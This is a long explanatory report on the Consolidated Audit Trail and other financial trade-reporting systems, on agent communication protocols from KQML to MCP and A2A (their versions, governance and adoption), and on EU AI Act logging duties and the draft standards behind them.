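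Firms could fix rejected reports on their own because the repository told them what was wrong, but a discrepancy between two firms' reports takes both firms to fix. ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025) therefore includes a test that counts new trades that only one side has reported when both had to. In June 2026, ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) showed a clear reduction in the gap between the numbers of trades and positions that the two sides reported. In the same slides, ESMA called the number of securities loans and similar deals with only one report "too high". A separate regulation requires both sides to report those deals.

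### Reconstructing 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes and recovered most of that in the next twenty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had their staff investigate the cause. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they released preliminary findings on 18 May and their full findings on 30 September, 21 weeks after the fall.

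The regulators had plenty of data. Since the 1980s they had been able to ask brokers for "electronic blue sheets" (the earlier questionnaires were on blue paper), which gave customers' names but covered only completed trades. The brokers' self-regulatory body, now called FINRA, had run an order log called OATS since a 1996 settlement with the SEC, and the options exchanges had built another after a settlement in 2000. Each exchange also had its own records. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes joining these sources as slow and prone to error, because regulators had to convert them into one format and some shared no field for matching records.

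The SEC proposed Rule 613 twenty days after the crash. When it adopted the rule in July 2012, it called the existing data systems "outdated and inadequate", as quoted in WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single record of every order in American shares and options from when a customer placed it until a broker cancelled or completed it.

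Rule 613 does not cover futures, so the CAT would have missed the order that regulators thought had started the 2010 crash. The staff findings traced much of the crash to one very large sell order in stock-index futures. With the CAT in place, regulators could still have followed the collapse through the share market much faster.

### Fourteen years to full operation

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | SEC proposes Rule 613 |
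| July 2012 | SEC adopts it |
| November 2016 | SEC approves the exchanges' plan |
| November 2018 | Exchanges start reporting, a year late |
| February 2019 | Exchanges drop the first contractor, Thesys, and choose FINRA |
| June and July 2020 | Brokers start reporting share orders, then simple options orders |
| April 2021 | Brokers add detail on share orders |
| September 2021 | FINRA retires OATS |
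| December 2021 | Brokers add complex options orders and the division of trades among accounts |
| July 2024 | Exchanges declare the CAT complete |

The SEC allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases, the last of which covered customer information. The order phases began with the reports most similar to the ones brokers already sent to OATS.

Every broker and exchange reports each time it receives an order, sends one to another firm, accepts one from another firm, changes or cancels one, or completes a trade. In an invented example, a customer asks a small broker, Ashby, to buy 500 shares. Ashby passes the order to a larger broker, Birch, which sends it to an exchange.

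| Reporter | Event | Reporter's own number | Number shared with the other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | receives customer's order | A71 | |
| Ashby | sends order to Birch | A71 | R5 |
| Birch | accepts order from Ashby | B20 | R5 |
| Birch | sends order to exchange | B20 | R9 |
| Exchange | accepts order from Birch | X3 | R9 |
| Exchange | completes trade | X3 | |

The exchange has no record of A71. But Ashby and Birch have both reported R5, and Birch and the exchange have both reported R9. The CAT's computers follow these shared numbers from A71 to X3 and give the whole series one CAT-Order-ID. The plan calls this a "daisy chain".

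The method suited the industry because firms did not have to change the messages they sent each other. The shared number is usually one the sender already puts in its order, such as the reference in tag 11 of a FIX message. Firms do not have to pass on a code created earlier in the chain, whereas banks must do so with a UETR.

A single reference would also work badly for orders. A payment usually stays in one piece, but a broker may combine fifty customers' orders into one and send it to the market in two hundred parts, much as an AI agent might merge several requests and divide the work among other agents. Each part would have to carry fifty references. Competitors who saw the same reference on many small orders could work out that somebody was buying a lot.

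The drawback is that one bad link breaks the chain. Before FINRA would retire OATS, brokers had to go 180 days with errors, including failures to link with other firms, at or below 5 per cent in reports as first submitted and 2 per cent after correction. Brokers met this condition, but if 2 per cent of links fail independently, an order that crosses five links has only a 90 per cent chance of a complete chain. With a UETR, the records on either side of a missing one would still have the same reference.

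Brokers report Monday's orders by 8 a.m. on Tuesday and hear about errors by noon. Regulators can use the raw data from Wednesday morning, brokers have until Thursday morning to send corrections, and the corrected and linked record is ready by 8 a.m. the following Tuesday. This is faster than in 2010, but investigators still have to work out what the data means once it is assembled.

Brokers must keep their computer clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and clocks they use only for manual orders within one second. Two brokers' computer clocks can therefore differ by a tenth of a second even when both comply. On a median day in March 2025, the American options exchanges published 243.8 billion quotes, an average of about a million every tenth of a second over a trading day of six and a half hours. Timestamps at that precision cannot show which record belongs to which order, or even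 which of two firms acted first.

FINRA's subsidiary still accepts reports in several formats and has to convert them, which SEC staff have found makes the data harder to interpret. In 2023 two industry groups suggested that taking reports straight from brokers' FIX software might have made reporting by both sides work better. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether firms should report in FIX, and whether the CAT should have to meet a fixed error rate.

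### Ten times the data

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the law firm Katten put the cost of building the system at more than $500 million.

Most of the excess cost came from volume. The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the assumed volume. Options quotes, which computers revise constantly and which seldom lead to a trade, had grown 28-fold in eight years. The SEC's forecast works out to about $3.80 per million records, and the exchanges' 2025 budget works out to about $1.60 per million at the 2024 volume.

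The SEC responded by letting the exchanges process and store less data. From late 2024 it relaxed the rules for options market makers' quotes, then the deadlines for linking records and the duty to reprocess late ones. In 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete everything older than three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. The 2026 budget fell to about $156 million, still nearly three times the forecast.

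The SEC also cut back the personal data it required. The original plan had brokers submit customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. Brokers and privacy campaigners objected that a database of every American investor would attract hackers. The SEC dropped those items in 2020 and stopped requiring Americans' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete the customer details they had already collected.

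CAT now identifies each customer only by a code. Each broker's software turns a customer's social security number into an interim value and submits only that value, which a separate database turns into a CAT customer ID. Someone with accounts at three brokers gets the same ID at all three, so an investigator can see that one person placed all the orders without knowing who the person is. To get a name, the investigator asks a broker through the blue-sheet system. The method is less reliable for foreigners, who may end up with two IDs if they give one broker a passport and another a national identity card.

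In late 2025 the exchanges asked for views on saving money by abolishing the customer IDs too. Many firms that had complained about the CAT's cost opposed the idea, because regulators would have sent them more blue-sheet requests to find out which customers had placed which orders. The New York Stock Exchange said it needed the IDs to police its own market.

The cuts to the CAT are the best evidence in its history that shared identifiers matter more than the volume of data. Regulators gave up old records, most options quotes older than six months, and every name and address. They kept the order links and customer IDs, because without them firms' records would be almost as hard to join as in 2010. More data still helps in some investigations, such as those into spoofing, where a trader places orders to mislead others and then cancels them. Investigators need those cancelled orders, which the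 blue sheets never included.

Some critics object even to the code. In July 2026 the SEC's inspector general was investigating a leak of the agency's case files. The leak strengthened calls to remove retail investors' identifiers as well. The American Securities Association, which represents regional brokers, said it proved that holding personal data was an ongoing risk (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

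### Who pays, and who decides

Nobody involved in the CAT had both the power to cut its budget and a strong reason to do it. The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT and vote on its budget. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of exchanges under common ownership held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers had an advisory committee but no vote, and the SEC used the data without paying for it.

In 2023 the SEC approved a formula for dividing the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) between exchanges and brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association sued. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the formula as arbitrary but left the CAT itself in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court objected that exchanges could pass their whole share on to brokers,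 and that the SEC had not updated its economic analysis. The exchanges then kept the system running on reserves they had collected under the rejected formula, over Citadel's objections.

The SEC's March 2026 replacement charges a third of the cost to the exchanges and FINRA, a third to buyers' brokers and a third to sellers' brokers, in proportion to the shares traded. It bars the exchanges from adding a fee that passes their third directly to their members. The two plaintiffs sued again, and SIFMA, the main trade association for large brokers, asked in May to file a brief supporting them.

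On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The audit trail would continue under a new rule. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would own and run the system, and that exchanges and brokers would send it substantially the same data. Clock tolerances would stay at 50 milliseconds and one second, with checks before the market opens and during the day. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget, which SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe had all supported in the spring.

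The plan would make one body responsible for both the scope and the cost of the CAT, unlike the present structure. It would also make funding depend on an annual vote in Congress, where the privacy objections have considerable support. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027 and has set no date for a final rule. The current fee formula lets the exchanges bill brokers only until 31 March 2028.

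## Protocols for software agents, 1993 to 2026

A bank can work out what a pacs.008 instructs it to do without knowing anything about the sender's computers. The first message standards for software agents, written in the 1990s, instead defined a message by what the sending program believed and wanted.

### Asking, telling and believing

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a research programme that the US Defense Department supported, and its draft specification dates from 1993. Its designers borrowed from speech-act theory, which treats an utterance as an action such as asking, promising or ordering. Every KQML message starts with a "performative", a word that names the action. In this invented example, a buying agent at Marlow asks Brandt's agent for a price:

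```
(ask-one
  :sender      marlow-buyer
  :receiver    brandt-sales
  :reply-with  q1
  :language    KIF
  :ontology    machine-parts
  :content     (price bearing-6204 ?p))
```

Brandt's agent would answer with `tell` and repeat the reference q1. The `:language` field gives the notation of the content, here a form of logic. The `:ontology` field names a formal vocabulary where both agents can look up "price" and "bearing". KQML defines only the outer layer of the message, so a program could route the message without understanding the content.

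The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), formed in 1996, followed with its Agent Communication Language, or FIPA-ACL. Sander and colleagues call it the first organised effort to standardise communication among agents. FIPA defined each performative in logic. Let B_s *p* mean that the sender believes *p*, and B_r *p* that the receiver does. Leaving out degrees of uncertainty, an agent may send "inform *p*" only if

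B_s *p* ∧ ¬B_s(B_r *p* ∨ B_r ¬*p*).

The sender believes *p* and does not think the receiver already believes that *p* is true or false. The intended effect is that the receiver believes *p*, written B_r *p*.

Suppose Brandt's agent informs Marlow's that four bearings are in stock, and the shelf is empty. Brandt's agent broke the standard only if it did not believe what it sent. Marlow cannot see inside Brandt's agent, and another company's program may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief. So nobody could test an agent for compliance from outside, or use the standard to settle a dispute. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how later researchers preferred to define messages by the commitments they create. An accepted offer, for example, commits the seller to deliver, and anyone with the messages and the delivery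 note can check whether it did. Payment messages already worked roughly this way.

Few firms outside research used either language. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) blame the vocabularies, which experts had to build and maintain by hand. The systems were often too rigid for open-ended work and fitted badly with the web interfaces that companies were adopting. Firms also had little reason to adopt an agent language when few others used one. A firm that wanted Brandt's prices could call Brandt's web interface with a few lines of code, but an agent language was useful only if Brandt had an agent too.

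Language models removed much of the need for hand-built vocabularies, because a model can read a plain description of what a program does and decide whether to use it, but agents still need to agree on what their messages mean. Yuan and colleagues examined 18 recent protocols and found that most handle transport and syntax much better than they clarify or verify meaning. If Marlow's agent asks for a price and Brandt's agent replies "18", both computers will accept the message, but the protocol's rules and syntax don't specify whether the 18 euros include tax and delivery.

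### How MCP connects an agent to tools

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. MCP connects an AI application, which the specification calls the host, to programs called servers. Each server gives access to a resource such as a stock database, a calendar or a folder of files. The host runs one client for each server. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol for controlling laboratory instruments, describes this layout as hub-and-spoke, meaning that the model in the middle can use every server but the servers cannot communicate with each other.

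A server can offer tools, which are functions the model can run, along with resources, which are data, and prompts, which are reusable instructions. The client asks for the tool list with a `tools/list` request. One entry from Brandt's stock server might be:

```
{"name": "check_stock",
 "description": "Units of a part in the Kassel warehouse,
                 and the next delivery date",
 "inputSchema": {
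   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"part": {"type": "string"},
                  "quantity": {"type": "integer"}},
   "required": ["part"]}}
```

The schema lets software reject a call with a missing part number. The host puts the description into the model's input so that the model can choose a tool and fill in the arguments. The client then sends a `tools/call` request. Messages use JSON-RPC, a convention in which each request has a method name, parameters and an identifier, and the reply repeats the identifier.

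Most calls finish after one reply. If a tool needs something from the user first, such as permission to delete data, the server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. For long jobs, an optional extension lets the server return a task that the client checks from time to time.

Remote servers that hold private data use OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with" buttons. The user logs in with an authorisation server, which issues the client a token to attach to its requests, so the agent never handles the password. A client may meet a server whose authorisation service has no record of it. Until 2026, clients commonly registered themselves with each new service. The Model Context Protocol project now prefers a client to publish one document about itself and use the document's address as its identity. The project also fixed a security flaw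 that arose when a client used several authorisation servers and confused one with another. The authorisation server's reply should now name its issuer, and the client must check that name before exchanging the login code for a token. In its release post for the 2026 version, the project reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

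### How A2A connects agents to each other

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let a client hand a job to another organisation's agent without seeing that agent's model, memory, plan or tools. An MCP client, by contrast, knows which function it is calling. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects: the Agent Card, the message, the task and the artifact, which is the task's output.

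An agent advertises itself with its card, a file at the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Brandt's might read as follows, abridged and without its address:

```
{"name": "Brandt Sales",
 "description": "Quotes prices for machine parts",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
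 "skills": [{"id": "quote", "name": "Quote for parts",
             "tags": ["bearings", "prices"],
             "examples": ["Price for 10 bearings, type 6204"]}]}
```

The interfaces are listed in order of preference, and a client uses the first one it supports. The skills have names, tags and examples but no shared vocabulary, so a language model usually chooses which agent to use.

The client starts a job by sending a message. The receiving agent can answer directly or create a task, which has its own identifier and moves through a fixed set of states.

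| State of the task | What the client can do |
|---|---|
| submitted, working | wait, or ask to cancel |
| input required | send the missing information |
| authorisation required | supply a credential or approval, or refuse |
| completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | nothing more on this task; a new request needs a new one |

By default, the client's request stays open until the task finishes or pauses. For longer work, the client can ask for an immediate reply and then poll for updates, which works even from behind a strict firewall, keep a connection open to receive updates as they happen, or register a web address to which the agent posts each change. The agent must try to deliver each post at least once and may send it more than once, so the client must be able to handle duplicates.

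Each card lists the login methods the agent accepts, and the client sends its credentials with every request. The card also tells the client where to send them, which makes it a target. Ghumare cites an attack in which somebody copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. Version 1.0 therefore specifies how to sign a card. The publisher rewrites the card in a standard form, with fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that equal cards always produce equal bytes, and then signs those bytes. The client repeats the rewriting and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that nobody altered the card after the holder of the key signed it. The client still has to decide whether the key belongs to Brandt, much as a test key was useful to a telex clerk only if the right bank had the tables.

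When an agent reaches a step it may not take alone, it moves the task to "authorisation required" and explains why. This change of state does not itself grant any authority. If the client is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain. Credentials should be sent outside the chain so that the agents in it cannot read them.

### One request through both protocols

Suppose Marlow's purchasing agent wants four bearings. It reads Brandt's card and sends this request, abridged:

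```
POST /message:send
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer (token)

{"message": {
   "messageId": "msg-1",
   "parts": [{"text": "Quote for 4 bearings, type 6204,
                       delivered to Leeds"}]},
 "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}}
```

Brandt's agent creates a task and returns it:

```
{"task": {"id": "task-58", "contextId": "ctx-9",
          "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}}}
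```

It then needs to know what is in the warehouse. This part of the job is invisible to Marlow. Brandt's agent acts as an MCP client and calls the company's stock server:

```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: check_stock

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "check_stock",
   "arguments": {"part": "6204", "quantity": 4},
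   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":
             "2026-07-28"}}}
```

The stock server replies that two are on the shelf and more will arrive on 9 October. Brandt's agent moves task-58 to "input required" and asks whether Marlow wants two now or all four later. Marlow's agent sends another message that quotes task-58 and chooses the later date. The finished task contains the quotation as an artifact:

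```
{"id": "task-58",
 "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
 "artifacts": [{"artifactId": "quote-1", "parts": [{"data": {
    "part": "6204", "quantity": 4, "unitPrice": "18.00",
    "currency": "EUR", "delivery": "2026-10-09"}}]}]}
```

A2A defines the task, its states and the division of an artifact into parts. Brandt chose the field names inside `data`, and the next supplier might write `price_per_item` instead. A language model will usually handle the difference, but Marlow's accounting software will not. In payments, the ISO 20022 dictionary and a usage guideline would have set those names. Under both protocols, Brandt's developers also decide whether the MCP call mentions task-58.

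Brandt could have offered its sales agent as a tool on an MCP server instead of using A2A. Predoaia and colleagues compared the two approaches by building the same system with each. A coordinating agent passed a written description to a second agent, which produced a software model from it. A third agent checked the model's syntax with a parser, a fourth used a language model to check it against the description, and the coordinator sent errors back for another attempt. Both versions supported the collaboration. The MCP version was substantially simpler, but the developers had to write the code that tracked the conversation and unfinished work, whereas A2A supplied that code. One team built the system for a small job with a fixed sequence of steps, so the test doesn't show how the protocols compare between companies that do not share code. It does suggest that many firms already using MCP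 for tools will see little reason to add A2A internally.

### ACP, ANP and AGNTCY

IBM introduced the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, a month before A2A. ACP used ordinary web requests, and developers could package an agent's description with its software so that agents on closed networks could find each other. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes the two projects as similar. ACP merged into A2A in August 2025. According to Microsoft, IBM Research now has a seat on A2A's technical steering committee.

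The merger came five months after ACP's launch, when few firms had systems that depended on either protocol. FIX and SWIFT agreed to converge in 2001, when both were already widely used, but never did. Agent developers avoided one such split mainly because they acted early.

Other projects address parts of the problem that A2A leaves open. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is for agents that meet on the open internet with no central directory. Each agent uses a decentralised identifier, a name whose owner proves control of it with a cryptographic key instead of relying on a registrar. AGNTCY, which Cisco started, offers shared services such as directories and identity for agents. Sander and colleagues expect some short-term pressure towards protocols that cover both tools and other agents, but several layered protocols in the long run, because a protocol that supports every kind of message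 is harder to adopt and an efficient one tends to support fewer kinds.

### Who owns the protocols, and who votes

Each of the two main protocols began as a single company's project. That would have worried Renato Polo, the Italian banker who feared becoming captive to Citibank's format, but the owners gave the protocols away within about a year. Published accounts disagree on some dates, so the table uses those given by the projects and their host foundations.

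| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A |
| 23 June 2025 | Google transfers A2A to the Linux Foundation |
| August 2025 | IBM's ACP merges into A2A |
| 9 December 2025 | Linux Foundation forms the Agentic AI Foundation, which takes over MCP |
| 12 March 2026 | A2A freezes version 1.0 |
| 28 July 2026 | MCP releases its fifth version |
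| 17 August 2026 | A2A moves to the Agentic AI Foundation |

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the A2A project with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, 2025). Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the founding projects of the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation for agent software, according to its formation announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). These projects included AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block's agent program goose. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported the hope that having A2A beside MCP would make it easier for companies to change AI suppliers.

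The foundation separates spending decisions from technical ones. A governing board, led by David Nalley, decides how to spend members' fees. Companies join in tiers, and under the Linux Foundation's usual arrangement, each top-tier member has a board seat and the lower tiers elect a few representatives between them. Ninety-seven companies joined in February 2026, 18 of them at the Gold level, including JPMorgan Chase and American Express (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

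The board does not write the protocols. For MCP, a group of Core Maintainers decides on written proposals, and Lead Maintainers can overrule the group. Maintainers take part as individuals, and no company owns a seat. A2A's steering committee is made up of representatives from the seven founding companies and IBM Research.

All eight of those companies sell software or computing services. SWIFT's voters in the 1970s were banks, which would have to pay to update their own systems for any change they approved. A firm like Marlow, which only uses agents, has no vote on either protocol, though it can comment and propose changes because both projects work in public. When a new version simplifies work for companies that run agents for thousands of customers but requires each customer to change its code, the companies that benefit are better represented than the customers.

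### Five versions of MCP in twenty-one months

MCP names its versions by date.

| Version | Some of the main changes |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | first release |
| 2025-03-26 | new way of carrying messages over the web; OAuth; several messages in one batch |
| 2025-06-18 | servers can ask the user for input; batches removed |
| 2025-11-25 | experimental support for long tasks |
| 2026-07-28 | sessions removed; formal deprecation rules |

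Support for batches lasted less than three months. No payment standard could have withdrawn a feature from its users that quickly. Most of the other changes added features that developers could ignore, but the 2026 version changed how every conversation starts.

In earlier versions, a client had to open with an `initialize` message. Client and server then agreed on a version, told each other what they supported, and could set up a session with its own identifier. If Brandt ran five copies of its stock server to handle the load and copy 3 opened the session, later requests had to reach copy 3, or all five copies had to share a record of who was connected. A FIX session binds two firms in a similar way. Brokers accept this because they need an ordered record of every order and keep only a few permanent links, whereas a server on the public internet may have thousands of clients that each connect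 briefly.

The 2026 version drops both the opening exchange and the session. Each request includes the protocol version and a description of the client, so any of Brandt's five copies can answer it. The tool's name also appears in the web headers, so a gateway can read it without opening the message. A server that has to remember something, such as a half-filled order, can issue a reference that the model passes back as an argument in the next call. The changes mostly help people who run large servers. Developers had to rewrite programs that relied on session identifiers.

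Old and new programs cannot communicate unless one of them supports both styles. In the specification, versions up to November 2025 are "legacy" and the July 2026 version is "modern".

| Client | Legacy server | Modern server | Server with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy only | works | fails | works |
| Modern only | fails | works | works |
| Both | works | works | works |

When a modern server receives a request for a protocol version it does not support, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, so the client can retry. A client that supports both styles can send an old server a harmless `server/discover` request and fall back to the old opening exchange if the response shows that the server needs it. This resembles SWIFT's 1977 arrangement, in which the sending bank's software chose telex or the new network depending on what each partner could receive.

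Most developers send these messages through a library, called a software development kit (SDK), so the library's default setting matters a good deal. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the documentation for the TypeScript library, a client uses the old opening exchange unless its developer chooses otherwise. The Ruby client negotiates the version automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*. A company can therefore install a TypeScript library that supports the 2026 version and go on sending 2025 messages. That default protects programs that work today, but it also gives developers no occasion to think about the change. Many equity firms stayed on early versions of FIX because they had no such occasion.

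Before 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project had no fixed procedure for retiring a feature. It replaced its original method of carrying messages over the web in March 2025, and a year later developers were still asking when the old method would be removed. According to the MCP proposal that set out the new rules for retiring features, large companies that support the protocol said at a maintainers' meeting in New York that having to support past versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt". The Core Maintainers agreed on the direction on 1 April 2026.

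The maintainers must now keep a deprecated feature in the specification for at least twelve months, or ninety days in urgent cases, before removing it. The July release deprecated five features, including the protocol's own logging messages, the original way of carrying messages over the web and the old way for clients to register themselves. Under the normal rule, the maintainers can remove them in July 2027 at the earliest. By comparison, SWIFT ran its old and new customer payment messages together for three years.

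Removing a feature from the MCP specification limits its use much less than SWIFT's end dates did. When SWIFT retired the MT 100, its network rejected the message. MCP requests go straight from client to server, with no operator in between to reject them, so two programs that both support a deleted feature can keep using it for as long as their owners like.

### The step to A2A 1.0

A2A changed its syntax after some firms had built on it, though before most had. The July 2025 version, 0.3, was already incompatible with earlier versions. SolaceLabs adopted it in *solace-agent-mesh 1.1.0*, which connects a company's agents. According to the release notes, all of a user's agents had to run the new release to communicate properly. One company can manage that, just as a central bank can switch all its participants in a day, but Marlow and Brandt would have had to arrange it with every other firm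 whose agents they deal with.

Version 1.0 broke compatibility again, for the sake of a format that the maintainers intend to keep stable.

| Item | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Address on the card | one main address | ordered list, each with its own version |
| Request to start a job | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| Finished state | `completed` | `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` |
| Kind of content | a `kind` label | the name of the field |

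These changes do not alter what a task is, but a program that looks for `completed` will wait forever when the other side writes `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, notes that different teams often maintain the agents in one system and release their software on different schedules.

The designers avoided a single switching date by putting the version on each interface. Brandt's card can list the same agent twice, at 1.0 and at 0.3, and each client uses the entry it supports. A request with no version header counts as 0.3, because most old clients were not built to send one. If Brandt offers only 1.0, an old client gets an error until Brandt adds the older interface. The firm that upgraded first therefore bears the burden of keeping late adopters connected, as early adopters did in Farrell and Saloner's models.

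The libraries arrived at different times. The JavaScript one reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, more than four months after the specification froze. The Java team's first preview of 1.0 contained breaking changes, and only a later candidate release added a compatibility layer for partners still on 0.3, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released*. Service providers run both versions too. Vectara sells AI agents, and its documentation, *A2A Protocol*, shows a 0.3 card at the standard address, so a client that looks there first finds the older version. Clix asks new customers to use 1.0 but treats any request without the header as 0.3, according to *Version Compatibility*.

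A2A's rules for future changes are somewhat more cautious. Under the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, maintainers who rename a field keep the old name, marked as deprecated, until at least the next major version.

### Downloads, supporters and use

Swift could report the exact share of payment instructions in ISO 20022 because the instructions passed through its computers. Nobody is in that position for agents, and no public count shows which versions of MCP or A2A deployed servers are running. Someone could make a partial count by sending `server/discover` to every public MCP server and fetching the Agent Card from every public A2A address, and operators of large gateways could total the version headers they see. These methods would miss the many servers inside company networks or on people's laptops, and a card that lists two versions does not show which one clients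 use.

The figures that the projects publish do not measure use directly. On 28 July 2026 MCP's release post put downloads of its main libraries at close to half a billion a month. On the same day Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Half a billion a month is about 190 a second, so many of these downloads must come from automated systems that fetch a fresh copy of a library each time they test or rebuild a program. A single busy project can account for thousands. The growth is evidence that more software includes MCP, but it does not show the number of servers, the number of calls or the version in use. The version is especially uncertain because a new library may send old messages by default.

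Support for A2A is usually reported as a count of organisations. In April, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 organisations, while Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported more than 100 technology companies, perhaps because it counted differently. Supporting a protocol commits a company to very little. Banks, for example, signed up for SEPA years before most of their customers used it.

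Named deployments are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside other companies' apps. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so that users can ask an assistant to start a call or send a message. The announcement also lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud platforms let customers run A2A agents, but this shows only that customers could use A2A.

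Actual traffic figures are rare. In MCP's release post, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said agents now make nearly 20 per cent of the interactive queries on its service each month. The figure measures agents' activity, but it is one firm's number in a promotional article, and Honeycomb's customers are mostly software engineers, who took up agents earlier than almost anyone.

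## Logging standards for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

MCP and A2A set rules for messages in transit, but neither specifies what a company must record after its agents act on those messages. MCP's maintainers also deprecated the protocol's own logging messages in July 2026. The rules for records are in an EU law whose logging duties do not yet apply, and in other texts that are voluntary or still in draft.

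### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and marking exams. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Neither annex covers an agent that buys bearings for Marlow.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after release, and oversee its operation. Article 12 specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked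 the result. For any other high-risk system, the provider (the firm that develops it) decides which events to record for those three purposes.

Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control. A large firm can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach.

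These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, citing late standards and member states' delays in setting up supervision and testing. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, but the official text came out on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first original date.

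The same regulation exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A developer could therefore release an agent in November 2027 and stay outside the rules, though the exemption may not last long if the developer replaces the underlying model every few months. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

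Even when the duties apply, they will not produce an audit trail across companies, because Article 12 concerns the traceability of one system. Three companies could each comply and still hold logs with no shared reference.

### Two standards still in draft

Article 12 is short, so providers need more detailed guidance to design their systems. The Act lets them rely on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has formally accepted. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply, but providers can also show compliance in other ways.

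VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association, describes the two relevant drafts. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems in general. Three things trigger an entry: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The entry should then contain

- error codes and messages, with their severity and impact;
- what the system did about the error, including retries, fallbacks, warnings to the user, escalation and recovery;
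- timestamps, identifiers for the components involved and, where privacy permits, for the user.

This list suits a system that breaks. An agent that smoothly completes a purchase it had no authority to make produces no error code.

The draft also doesn't require a fixed schema. An annex offers a sample data structure that firms can adapt. The draft is looser than ISO 20022 without usage guidelines, because ISO 20022 at least fixed the names of its elements.

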